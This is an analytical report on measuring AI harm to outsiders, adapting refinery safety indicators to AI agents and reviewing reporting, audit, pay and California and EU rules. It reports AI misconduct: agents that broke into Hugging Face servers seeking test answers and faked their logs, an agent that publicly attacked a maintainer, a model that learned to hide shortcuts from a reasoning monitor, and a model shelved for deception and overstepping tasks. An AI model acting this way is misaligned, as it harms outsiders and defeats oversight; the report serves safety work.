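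Careful editors could fix duplicates and dates, but the selection of cases is harder to fix, because a database contains only harm that somebody noticed, traced to AI and made public. Anthropic's incidents began in April but became public at the end of July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. A chart by publication date would show a sudden rise in AI break-ins that summer, even though part of the increase came from companies looking for them. A developer that searches 141,006 runs and publishes what it finds would also look worse in such a chart than one that never checks.

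Databases seldom record exposure either. Anthropic's review gives a rate because the company also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, but a collection of news stories includes no such count. If the number of entries doubles in a year, agents may have become more dangerous, people may be using twice as many, or journalists may have become more interested.

All the break-ins described here, and apparently the wiki takeover, came from developers' own training and tests or from specialist testers, none from an ordinary business like the freight company. One possible explanation is that products on sale are safer. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during hacking tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Another possible explanation is that nobody has searched ordinary businesses' logs for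 such incidents.

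## Which indicators would show a growing risk to outsiders from AI?

An ordinary deployer such as the freight company could search its own logs for harm to outsiders, but it would first have to decide what to look for. API's refinery standard is a useful starting point, although some of the reasons it works in refineries don't apply to AI agents. It sorts events into tiers, from serious releases down to weaknesses in management.

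### What does not carry over from refineries

No measure can define a harmful AI output the way weight can define a refinery leak, because the harm depends on who or what receives the output. An explanation of how a toxin works could help a student or a poisoner, and a burst of booking requests that would barely affect Amazon's servers could crash a small warehouse's. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) similarly points out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory.

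An indicator that counts effects instead of outputs can avoid part of this problem. Engineers can often tell from logs whether an agent entered, changed or interrupted a system without its owner's permission, but not whether a chatbot's false statement harmed the person it described. For that, people would have to judge a random sample under written rules, and the trend would be meaningful only while the rules stayed the same.

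It is also unclear what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If one bug crashes the servers of 300 warehouses, a company could report both the number of faults its engineers have to find (one) and the number of businesses harmed (300).

A refinery's operators also know which chemicals it holds, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose AI system can hurt people. Ziosi and colleagues note that the standard methods for finding hazards were designed for bounded systems, and they repeat a warning that published lists of AI risks can seem more complete than they are. They also find that many developers' frameworks focus more on what a model can do than on how customers set it up.

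That emphasis could miss a lot of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Harm occurred more often alongside misuse and failures of governance or deployment than alongside defects in the model, and some of the children harmed had never used the system. An indicator can allow for hazards missing from its list by including an "other" category, though it will still miss kinds of harm that nobody has noticed. If the share of reports in that category rises from 5% to 20%, the list is out of date.

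Unlike a valve, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. Attackers also adapt, dropping methods that fail. A company can respond by testing its safeguards without warning, inside the live product, using a fixed set of old attacks and some new ones. Repeating the old attacks lets the company compare results from one quarter to the next, and adding new ones shows whether engineers have merely tuned the safeguard to the old set. These tests cannot prove that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

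Counts of real attacks are harder to correct. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) could not determine from public data whether AI cyberattacks were becoming more harmful relative to exposure. Attackers don't announce themselves, and failed attacks go unreported.

AI products also change from month to month, and a safety test done before release can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how customers can make an existing model more capable by giving it tools, combining several copies or paying for more computing while it works. They cite a model that beat a generally stronger rival on several benchmarks by processing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

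An indicator can account for changes in the model version, tools and permissions if the company records them for every event and every batch of tasks. But the more finely analysts divide the record, the less evidence each part contains.

Finally, an agent can affect strangers anywhere, unlike a refinery, whose neighbours live at known addresses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the companies running agents may not be able to see these effects. Victims may not know who is responsible, either. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that researched a software maintainer who had rejected its work, then publicly attacked that person. They list both the agent's operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

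A deployer can narrow this gap by logging every outside system its agents interact with, so that it can find their owners later. It still won't see indirect harm, such as a clinic running short of supplies because the warehouse lost its order records.

### Proposals for reporting AI near misses

Severe harm is too rare to show a trend, so several proposals focus on near misses. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. In one hospital study they cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

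They add that reducing near misses can also reduce harm. As with Heinrich's triangle, this depends on the near misses and the harm having common causes. For example, an agent misspelling a stranger's name is little evidence of whether agents will delete strangers' databases.

Near-miss reporting is still uncommon for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Gomez and colleagues reviewed the rules in force in April 2026 and found no binding AI framework that required companies to report near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring signs of AI risk, but only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

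Sources disagree on whether reporting should be compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses, because overly broad legal duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum is an industry body, so those duties would fall on its members. Sidhu and colleagues cite other researchers who want companies to report every incident, including near misses.

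Experience with voluntary reporting is mixed. The US aviation reporting system, run by NASA, has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA has no power to punish airlines, which encourages people to be candid. A similar system for US railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation is the right model for AI, because developers are competing hard, have been reluctant to share technical details and sell to many industries. If few developers joined, a voluntary system would provide little information about the industry, though a legal duty to report wouldn't guarantee honest reports.

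Who can submit a report matters just as much to outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system through which developers and downstream users could report incidents, but the warehouse is neither. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's question about who was affected focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD's covers a wider range of groups, including children and businesses.

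Wei and Heim would also let third parties and ordinary citizens report incidents. They point to US monitoring of pesticides, which draws on doctors, hospitals and poison control centres as well as farm workers, so a doctor can report the poisoning of someone who never bought the pesticide.

Other proposals deal with what happens inside a company. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy ways for people to report near misses and fixed routines for turning the reports into better tests and policies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) states that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, details of the system and information about its tools, none of which are in databases built from news stories.

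McDermid and colleagues make the suggestion closest to refinery practice, which is to count each time a safeguard is triggered. Google DeepMind's framework had mentioned keeping the number of incidents below a set level, but that makes little sense if an incident means a catastrophe. Several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm, so a company could instead set a limit on how often they are triggered and learn from these events without waiting for someone to be hurt.

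### Four tiers of indicators

The table shows an example scheme for a company whose AI agents act on outside systems. "Published" marks ideas taken from AI proposals or laws, and "analogy" marks measures adapted from hazardous industry. Similar measures for AI may exist elsewhere.

| Tier and event | Exposure | Who can observe it | What it misses | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1.** An outsider dies, needs hospital treatment or loses more than a set sum, with linked losses added together | Tasks run | Victims, hospitals, police, insurers | Harm that nobody traces to AI | Published: legal definitions of severe harm, and grouping from Gomez and colleagues. Analogy: counting outsiders separately, as API does |
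| **2.** An agent enters, changes or interrupts an outside system without permission | Tasks that involve outside systems | The deployer, from logs; the system's owner | Harm done by words or by permitted actions | Analogy with losses of containment |
| **2.** A non-user reports harm and the company confirms it | Tasks run | The person harmed | People who don't know that AI was involved | Published: public reporting, from Wei and Heim. Analogy: tracking it as a rate |
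| **3.** Only the last safeguard stops an action that could have caused severe harm | Tasks run | The deployer or developer | Dangerous actions that no safeguard noticed | Published: counting triggered safeguards, from McDermid and colleagues. Analogy: counting only the last one |
| **4.** A safeguard misses a dangerous action planted by testers | Planted tests | Testers, outside auditors | Dangers unlike the planted ones | Analogy with alarm tests |
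| **4.** A serious known fault is still open after its deadline | All serious known faults | Engineers, auditors | Faults that nobody has found | Analogy with overdue inspections |
| **4.** The company fails to warn an affected outsider within 24 hours | All outsiders who need a warning | The company, the person warned | Victims whose existence nobody suspects | Analogy with emergency warnings to a plant's neighbours |

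Adding linked losses together matters because AI can cause great harm through many small incidents. Gomez and colleagues discuss the use of Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The people pictured may never have used Grok. On a five-point severity scale, one image might score two or three, but millions together would score four or five. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine IT incidents with the same root cause.

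The first Tier 2 indicator has a deliberately low threshold. It counts an agent entering a system even if the agent takes nothing, just as a leak counts even when nobody is downwind. The warehouse crash also counts, because the warehouse had allowed the agent to send booking requests but not to interrupt its server.

Tier 3 needs more careful reading because its count depends on which safeguard comes last. Suppose the freight company relies first on the model's training, then on limits on its permissions, then on an automated monitor, and finally on a member of staff who approves dangerous actions. If the monitor gets worse, more dangerous actions reach the member of staff and the count correctly rises. If the company removes the approval step, the monitor becomes the last safeguard and the new count can't be compared with the old one. The company should therefore record which safeguard stopped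 each action. It should list separately any actions that only the warehouse's own firewall stopped, because all four of the company's safeguards failed in those cases.

A count of overdue faults can hide how many people they endanger. A fault left open for 30 days is present during 15 million tasks if the agent runs 500,000 a day, but during only 3,000 if it runs 100 a day. Reporting the number of tasks run after the deadline for fixing a fault would show this difference.

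The warning indicator has to include people the company never reaches. Suppose an agent damages five warehouses' records, and the company warns four of them after 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours but can't identify the fifth. The average warning time of five hours looks good only because it leaves out the fifth warehouse. The share of affected warehouses warned within a day counts all five, and in this case it is four out of five.

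### A reporting channel for people who are not users

Outsiders need a public form for reporting harm that doesn't require an account, a contract or any knowledge of which model was involved. The warehouse, for example, couldn't use a complaints button inside the freight company's app because it has no account. The form should ask what happened, when, which system was affected and whether the harm is continuing. Wei and Heim report that some developers have no channel for harm reports from users or the public, and that existing forms don't always record what harm occurred.

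Outsiders also need to know whom to contact. An agent could attach its operator's name and a contact address to every request it sends, as some lorries carry a phone number for complaints about the driving. For agents without this label, a regulator or an industry body could run a shared complaint form and pass reports on to the companies likely to be operating them.

Human reports add a lot even where automatic monitoring is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure doesn't show how many of those people were outsiders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes that agents file incident reports, with filters to remove spurious ones. This could be quick and cheap, but an agent may not know what damage it did, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs.

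Reports from outsiders can also be used to check the company's logs. Suppose the logs contain 40 unauthorised effects in a year. Outsiders report 10, of which the logs had recorded only four. The logs therefore caught 40% of the events that outsiders noticed. If they caught the same share of all events, the true total would be

40 ÷ 0.4 = 100

Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. With only ten reports, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 330. The estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high, because dramatic events tend to appear in the logs and attract complaints, while quiet ones do neither.

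### A deployer's two quarters

Suppose a fast-growing deployer's agents run five times as many tasks in the second quarter as in the first. The company's last safeguard is an employee who must approve any action it classes as dangerous, such as deleting records on another business's system.

| Indicator | First quarter | Second quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 50 million |
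| Complaints per 100,000 tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Number of complaints | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Unauthorised effects on outside systems, per million tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Number of unauthorised effects | 20 | 50 |
| Dangerous actions stopped only by the last safeguard | 2 | 10 |
| Severe harm to outsiders | 0 | 0 |

The complaint rate halved, and with thousands of complaints in each quarter, the fall is far too large to be luck. But if most complaints come from customers annoyed about late bookings, the rate measures the quality of the service, not the risk to outsiders. The rate could also have fallen because someone moved the complaints button, yet a board that saw only the rate would conclude that the product had become twice as good.

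The two lines on unauthorised effects show that an average task has become safer for outsiders, but the number of outside systems affected has risen from 20 to 50. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of falling harm per use and growing exposure "mitigating", and warn that it can coexist with a large and growing amount of harm.

They found the same pattern in a real case. They estimate that conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, even though their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots.

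The people in those conversations had chosen to use a chatbot, and many may have benefited. An outside business gets nothing from the deployer's extra 40 million tasks, so the rate per task is a poor measure of the risk to that business. If the agents dealt with the same 10,000 outside businesses in both quarters, and no business suffered more than one effect, each business's chance of suffering one rose from 0.2% to 0.5%. If the number of businesses grew to 50,000, the chance fell to 0.1%. The board would need to know how many outside businesses the agents dealt with in each quarter.

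The Tier 3 line would be the most specific reason for concern. In the second quarter, the company relied on one person's attention ten times to prevent potentially severe harm. The rate per task didn't change, but the person approving actions may have had five times as many requests to read. That could make mistakes more likely, and neither the complaint rate nor the count of unauthorised effects would show the increased risk.

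Tests from Tier 4 could. Suppose testers plant 30 dangerous requests among the real ones and the staff approve three of them, a failure rate of 10%. If staff miss real requests at the same rate, the number that got past them in the second quarter is roughly

10 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1

Three failures in 30 tests are compatible with a true failure rate of 2% to 27%, which would put the estimated number of unnoticed dangerous actions between about 0.2 and 3.6. Even so, the board would learn that one dangerous action may already have got through without anyone noticing. The count of zero severe harms doesn't rule that out, because a dangerous action doesn't always cause harm and victims don't always report it.

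The absence of severe harm in 60 million tasks is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a true rate of one severe event in 20 million tasks. At that rate, the company should expect two or three severe events in another quarter with 50 million tasks.

Chance could also explain more of the other changes than the table suggests, because one fault can cause several unauthorised effects. If every effect were independent, a fall from 2 to 1 per million would be fairly convincing, since chance would produce one that large only about once in a hundred times. But if three faults caused the 20 effects in the first quarter and six caused the 50 in the second, the company would be comparing three faults in 10 million tasks with six in 50 million. Chance would produce a fall in the fault rate at least that large nearly one time in five.

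The Tier 3 rate is even less certain. With two events in one quarter and ten in the next, the true rate per task could now be anywhere from about a fifth of its old level to nine times that level. At 50 million tasks a quarter, the company would need roughly two quarters of data from before a change and two from after it to have a good chance of telling a doubled rate from chance. By then it would probably have replaced the model. The board would learn more, and sooner, from a written account of each of the ten actions, including how the agent got past the earlier safeguards and what would have happened if the member of staff had approved the action.

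### How likely is a precursor to become a disaster?

The company might want to combine its precursors into one number, as Norway's regulator does for offshore oil and gas, by multiplying the number of events of each kind by their chance of becoming a disaster and adding the results. But those chances are mostly guesswork. If each of the ten actions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and every quarter had ten of them, there would be one disaster every 25 years on average. If the chance was 1 in a million, there would be one every 25,000 years. The company's records couldn't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

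Nuclear analysts can start with a model of the plant and decades of data on how often its pumps and generators fail. An analyst assessing an AI agent that was about to change records on another organisation's system would have to estimate the chance that the deployer's staff would approve the action, that the other system would accept the change, that nobody would notice in time, and that the damage would then be disastrous. The last three depend on an organisation the analyst may know nothing about. The same change might delay a warehouse's work by a day or lead a hospital to give a patient the wrong drug.

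Errors in these estimates multiply. Suppose each of the four could be three times too high or too low. If all were wrong in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 81 (3⁴). If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, but the result could still easily be nine times too high or too low.

The estimates may also depend on one another. McDermid and colleagues ask whether the engineering idea of common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at once, could help in judging AI safeguards. If the monitor and the agent use the same model, the same instruction may make both fail. Attackers make the problem worse than it is with accidental equipment failures, because an attacker who finds one weak safeguard will concentrate on it.

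Ziosi and colleagues add that many AI safeguards have no long record of use from which to estimate their reliability. Experts can estimate the missing figures, but little research has examined the limits of that method for AI.

Ranking precursors requires less knowledge than adding them up. If an analyst's estimates are all ten times too high, the total will be too high by the same factor, but the ranking won't change. Analysts can make some comparisons without estimating probabilities. If two actions could have done the same damage to the same kind of system, and permission limits stopped one while the other got past both the limits and the monitor, the one that got further should rank higher.

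It is uncertain how to rank two events when one came closer to causing harm and the other could have caused more. Suppose one agent nearly sent false invoices to a few small businesses. The analyst puts the chance of harm between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 and the loss at $50,000, so the expected loss is between $500 and $5,000. Another agent tried to reach a water company's pump controls, and an early safeguard stopped it. The analyst puts the chance of harm between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and the loss at $100 million, so the expected loss is between $1,000 and $100,000. Because the ranges overlap, the analyst can't tell from these figures which event was worse, and the company should investigate both.

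Gomez and colleagues sort incidents, without using probabilities, into those that need an international response, those that call for an alert and those to set aside. They automatically put a few kinds in the first category, such as a developer losing control of a model or a model helping with a biological weapon, even if nobody has been hurt. A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that could affect other systems or countries.

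The researchers tried the method on ten incidents and variations of them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might classify the cases differently. In one incident, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to a platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens. Little harm followed, but the method produced an alert because an attacker could have done much more with the same access. The method excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That is defensible for an AI reporting system, but it shows how a potentially deadly event can be left out of the ranking for lack of information.

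A company can use a ranking to decide which events to investigate first, but not to tell whether the total risk is rising, because there is always an event at the top of the list. A ranking also works better if it includes faults as well as events. If an agent entered one stranger's server and left without touching anything, the event would rank low. But if the cause was a flaw shared by every copy of the model, fixing that flaw might be the company's most urgent job.

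## What makes a company act on an indicator instead of managing the number?

An AI company could track every precursor on its list and still not act on the results. At Texas City, BP's own figures showed that losses of containment were rising. Hopkins writes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that this was a critical indicator but "not a measure that mattered to BP". It was no harder to read than the injury rate, but only the injury rate counted towards bonuses.

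### Safety in pay

The Baker Panel recommended that a "significant proportion" of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay, and much of other staff's bonuses, depend on meeting process safety goals. Hopkins agrees. He thinks BP's bonuses influenced people at Texas City, even though safety was a small part of the formula, because a bonus is also a form of praise.

He doubts that the money itself matters to the most senior executives. Suppose an executive at an AI developer holds $50 million of the company's shares and can earn a safety bonus of $200,000. If delaying a dangerous model would lower the share price by 1%, the executive would lose $500,000, so a safety bonus would have to work through pride and reputation.

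Once a number affects pay, people have a reason to improve it by any means available. Hopkins worries most about measures of activity. A plant that can spare 1,600 staff hours for training can put 200 people through an eight-hour course or 400 through a four-hour one. The shorter course doubles the number trained, and a manager who chooses it may sincerely believe four hours is enough. Similarly, an AI company that rewarded its safety team for closing incident investigations could get more of them closed but learn less from each.

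A failure rate is harder to improve this way, because understating it takes some dishonesty. Hopkins would therefore be very careful about tying bonuses to activity measures. If a team falls behind on its tests, he would first check whether it has enough people.

Even failures have to be defined in detail before a company can count them. The Baker Panel counted a burning scaffold board in a process unit and a shorted 120-volt switch as fires, but not a fire in an office rubbish bin. A company that rewarded engineers for reducing unauthorised entries by AI agents would have to decide whether a failed login counts, and whether an entry counts if staff had mistaken the server for part of a test.

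Hopkins also wants goals that each manager can influence. For example, a personnel manager can't stop gas leaks but can keep safety-critical jobs filled. The goals don't have to be numerical. He describes a chief executive who rates senior staff on a four-step scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all". At an AI developer, the head of sales could have a goal of not giving customers' agents more access than their tasks require.

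There is little public evidence on whether AI developers link pay to the safety of third parties. The nearest example is Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. This followed break-ins by Chinese and Russian hackers and concerns the security of Microsoft's products, not harm by AI agents to third parties. Transocean's formula is public because listed US companies must explain executive pay to their shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample, so outsiders could not look up the two companies' formulas in the same way.

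### A measure that improved while behaviour got worse

With AI, a failure rate can improve misleadingly even if everyone is honest, because training can change what the measure detects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which developers search for signs of cheating.

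The table gives the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the answers that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

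Anyone who watched only the first line would have thought the model was becoming more honest in its work. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 112 of them. If the 26% rise reflects a real increase, it took 1,260 at the end and didn't mention about 459 of them. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to 801.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run was small and not part of any model Google sells, so the percentages don't apply to its products. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

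Agents taking a shortcut may intrude on outsiders' property, as OpenAI's agents did when they looked for test answers on Hugging Face's servers. If training had taught the agents to leave such plans out of their reasoning, a monitor reading that reasoning could have raised fewer alerts while the agents broke into more systems. Developers may also not know how far a model can control what it writes. Cheng points out that the test showing Gemini 3.1 Pro to be unusually good at this was created only after the model's release.

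Google could see the problem because it examined the answers as well as the reasoning. A company deploying an agent could similarly compare the agent's account of its work with the logs of the systems it accessed. The comparison would stay useful only if the company kept it out of training. Otherwise, the agent might learn to avoid whatever the comparison detects without becoming safer.

### The model OpenAI held back

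In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

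In this case, a company lost a product because of a poor test result. BP's leak count at Texas City never had a comparable effect. The test result was also relevant to outsiders, since an agent that exceeds its authorised task may end up in somebody else's system.

OpenAI has made little public about how it reached the decision. Outsiders don't know whether its leaders were following the advice of the internal group that reviews safeguards, how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI had set a numerical limit beforehand. They therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better model.

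The circumstances also made restraint easier than usual. The news came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and ten days after California's governor ordered a study of tougher rules, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing. A replacement was also nearly ready: GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI wrote that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. That suggests the decision was not an exception, but a poor result on a model with no successor nearly ready would be a better test.

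### Monitors and internal auditors

Besides its recommendations on pay, the Baker Panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually on whether the company was carrying out the panel's recommendations. A monitor who reports to the board can bypass managers whose bonuses depend on good news. But the monitor, like the panel, covered only BP's US refineries, so the monitor gave the board no independent view of drilling in the Gulf of Mexico.

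Internal audit is a permanent arrangement of this kind. Listed companies and banks have long used internal auditors, who report directly to the board on whether the company's controls work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that independent checks at AI developers extend to the whole organisation. The existing checks are mostly security certifications and assessments of particular models.

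The paper describes three levels of audit. The third column of the table applies them to the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

| Level | What auditors examine | A question about OpenAI's tests | How fast the findings go out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Behaviour, dangerous abilities and the quality of tests | Were agents probing systems they had no reason to touch? | Fast |
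| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | Was the reasoning monitor running? | More slowly |
| Governance | Who can decide what, and how warnings reach them | When did staff on call have to stop a test? | Slowest |

The last two questions would have taken fairly little effort to ask, and either could have exposed a weakness before July. Audits of models cost more, delay releases more, and need repeating often. According to the paper, major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so about three could occur between annual audits.

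Auditors who can read logs and code give better assurance than auditors who see only policies, but each additional person with access could leak a model or have their login stolen. An outside firm is more independent than the company's own staff, but hiring one gives more outsiders access. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting how long auditors have access and how sensitive the material they see is, or having them work in a closed environment. They also mention that it is difficult to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders.

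Auditors could also repeat the error in the freight company's risk register. They usually choose what to examine based on the organisation's own risk profile, so if the profile omits outsiders' losses, they may reasonably examine something else. The board would have to tell them to count those losses too. Even then, the findings go to the board, which can keep them private.

### Publishing the numbers

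Publication lets customers, investors, journalists and neighbours put pressure on a company. The best-known evidence that this can work comes from climate policy. In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that the companies affected cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies, with no significant fall in profit margins.

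The researchers used emissions data from the EU's carbon market, which already covered both groups, so the cut is unlikely to be just a change in how companies counted emissions. Other British climate policies of the time could explain part of it. Because much of the data was already public, the result also suggests that making a number prominent can matter even if specialists could already find it.

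Emissions harm outsiders, so this case is closer to AI than most workplace safety research is. But a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, and an installation can't lower its total by failing to look for emissions. Neither is true of AI incidents. Suppose one developer's agents make 100 unauthorised entries a year, and the company finds and publishes 60. After some bad headlines, it searches less thoroughly. The next year the agents make 120 entries and the company finds only 36, so the published figure falls by 40% while the actual number rises by 20%.

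A rule could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to publish how much they searched as well as what they found. Anthropic did both when it disclosed six runs out of 141,006. An auditor could then search a random sample of the same records to see what the company had missed.

### California's plans

Laws can require such checks, but a company may still have a lot of control over the standard it has to meet. SB 53 requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to a California Assembly summary. The state can seek a penalty if a developer breaks the law, but the developer decides how demanding its framework is.

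On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies two months to study four changes to the law:

- independent verifiers based inside large developers' laboratories, to carry out regular audits
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- a "kill switch" for the most capable models, with regular checks that it works
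- a wider definition of a critical safety incident, to cover recent cases in which developers lost control of their models

Newsom's order put duties on agencies, not companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not yet require a shutoff. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

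The recommendations followed on 18 November and went further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would write baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

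| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | In force |
| SB 813 | Sets up a system of independent organisations that assess AI for safety risks | Signed in September; the state must publish application criteria by 1 May 2027 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence | Signed in September; first deadline 1 December 2027 |
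| November recommendations | Add state standards, compulsory testing, shutdown powers and wider incident reporting | Proposals |

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even if a bill passed immediately, compulsory verification would need enough qualified verifiers, and the state is still working out how to approve them.

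Of these proposals, the wider definition of an incident would most change what the state can see. A reassuring count of zero incidents could become a higher number that officials have to explain.

Shutdown powers would help only if somebody noticed the danger in time. OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own tests, so a shutdown order based on its report would have come too late to prevent the attack. The staff who had let the test continue in June already had a shutdown switch, but they needed a rule for when to use it. A verifier could test such a rule by staging a suspicious event without warning and timing how long staff take to stop the agents.

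The likely objections resemble those to internal audit. Verification that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a developer earning $10 billion, but 10% from one earning $50 million, which is an argument for confining the most expensive checks to the largest developers, as the September order did for on-site verifiers. Spies and thieves would also target verifiers inside laboratories. That risk is real, even if developers may raise it to avoid scrutiny, and a stolen model could harm outsiders too.

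### Deadlines in the EU

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the serious incidents that the Act makes them report, the code sets deadlines for a first report:

| Incident | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
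| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Another part of the code, which Gomez and colleagues discuss, requires companies to assess how well they manage serious risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

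The code covers more than SB 53 does, because a serious break-in can qualify even if nobody dies or gets hurt. Its coverage still depends largely on what counts as "serious", as the uncertainty over DseWiki showed. The deadlines also start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so they put no pressure on it to look for break-ins like those that went unnoticed in Anthropic's records. A duty to search test logs every month would create that pressure.

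### Penalties and candour

Developers might respond to stricter duties by writing less down. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad duties can discourage candour, and although it has an interest in lighter rules, the warning is realistic. If an investigation might end in a fine, a company's lawyers may advise staff not to speculate in writing about how close an agent came to causing harm.

Whether a fine makes a company report an incident depends on the fine's size, the chance of being caught, and whether the fine is for the incident or for hiding it. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If an honest report would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million, a company that cared only about money would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. A $100 million fine would make reporting worthwhile if the chance of being caught was above 20%. But if a fine that large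 were for the incident itself instead of for hiding it, the company would have another reason to avoid discovering incidents.

A law could therefore punish concealment heavily and treat a prompt report of a near miss leniently. That would give developers some of the protection that encourages people to report candidly to NASA's aviation safety reporting system. The leniency should not reduce compensation, because a warehouse that lost money in the crash needs it back even if the freight company was honest about what happened.

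The chance of being caught depends largely on employees, who may be the only people to see both an alert and what management did about it. SB 53 protects some developers' employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. An engineer who saw agents enter a small business's server might not be protected, because the damage could be far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.
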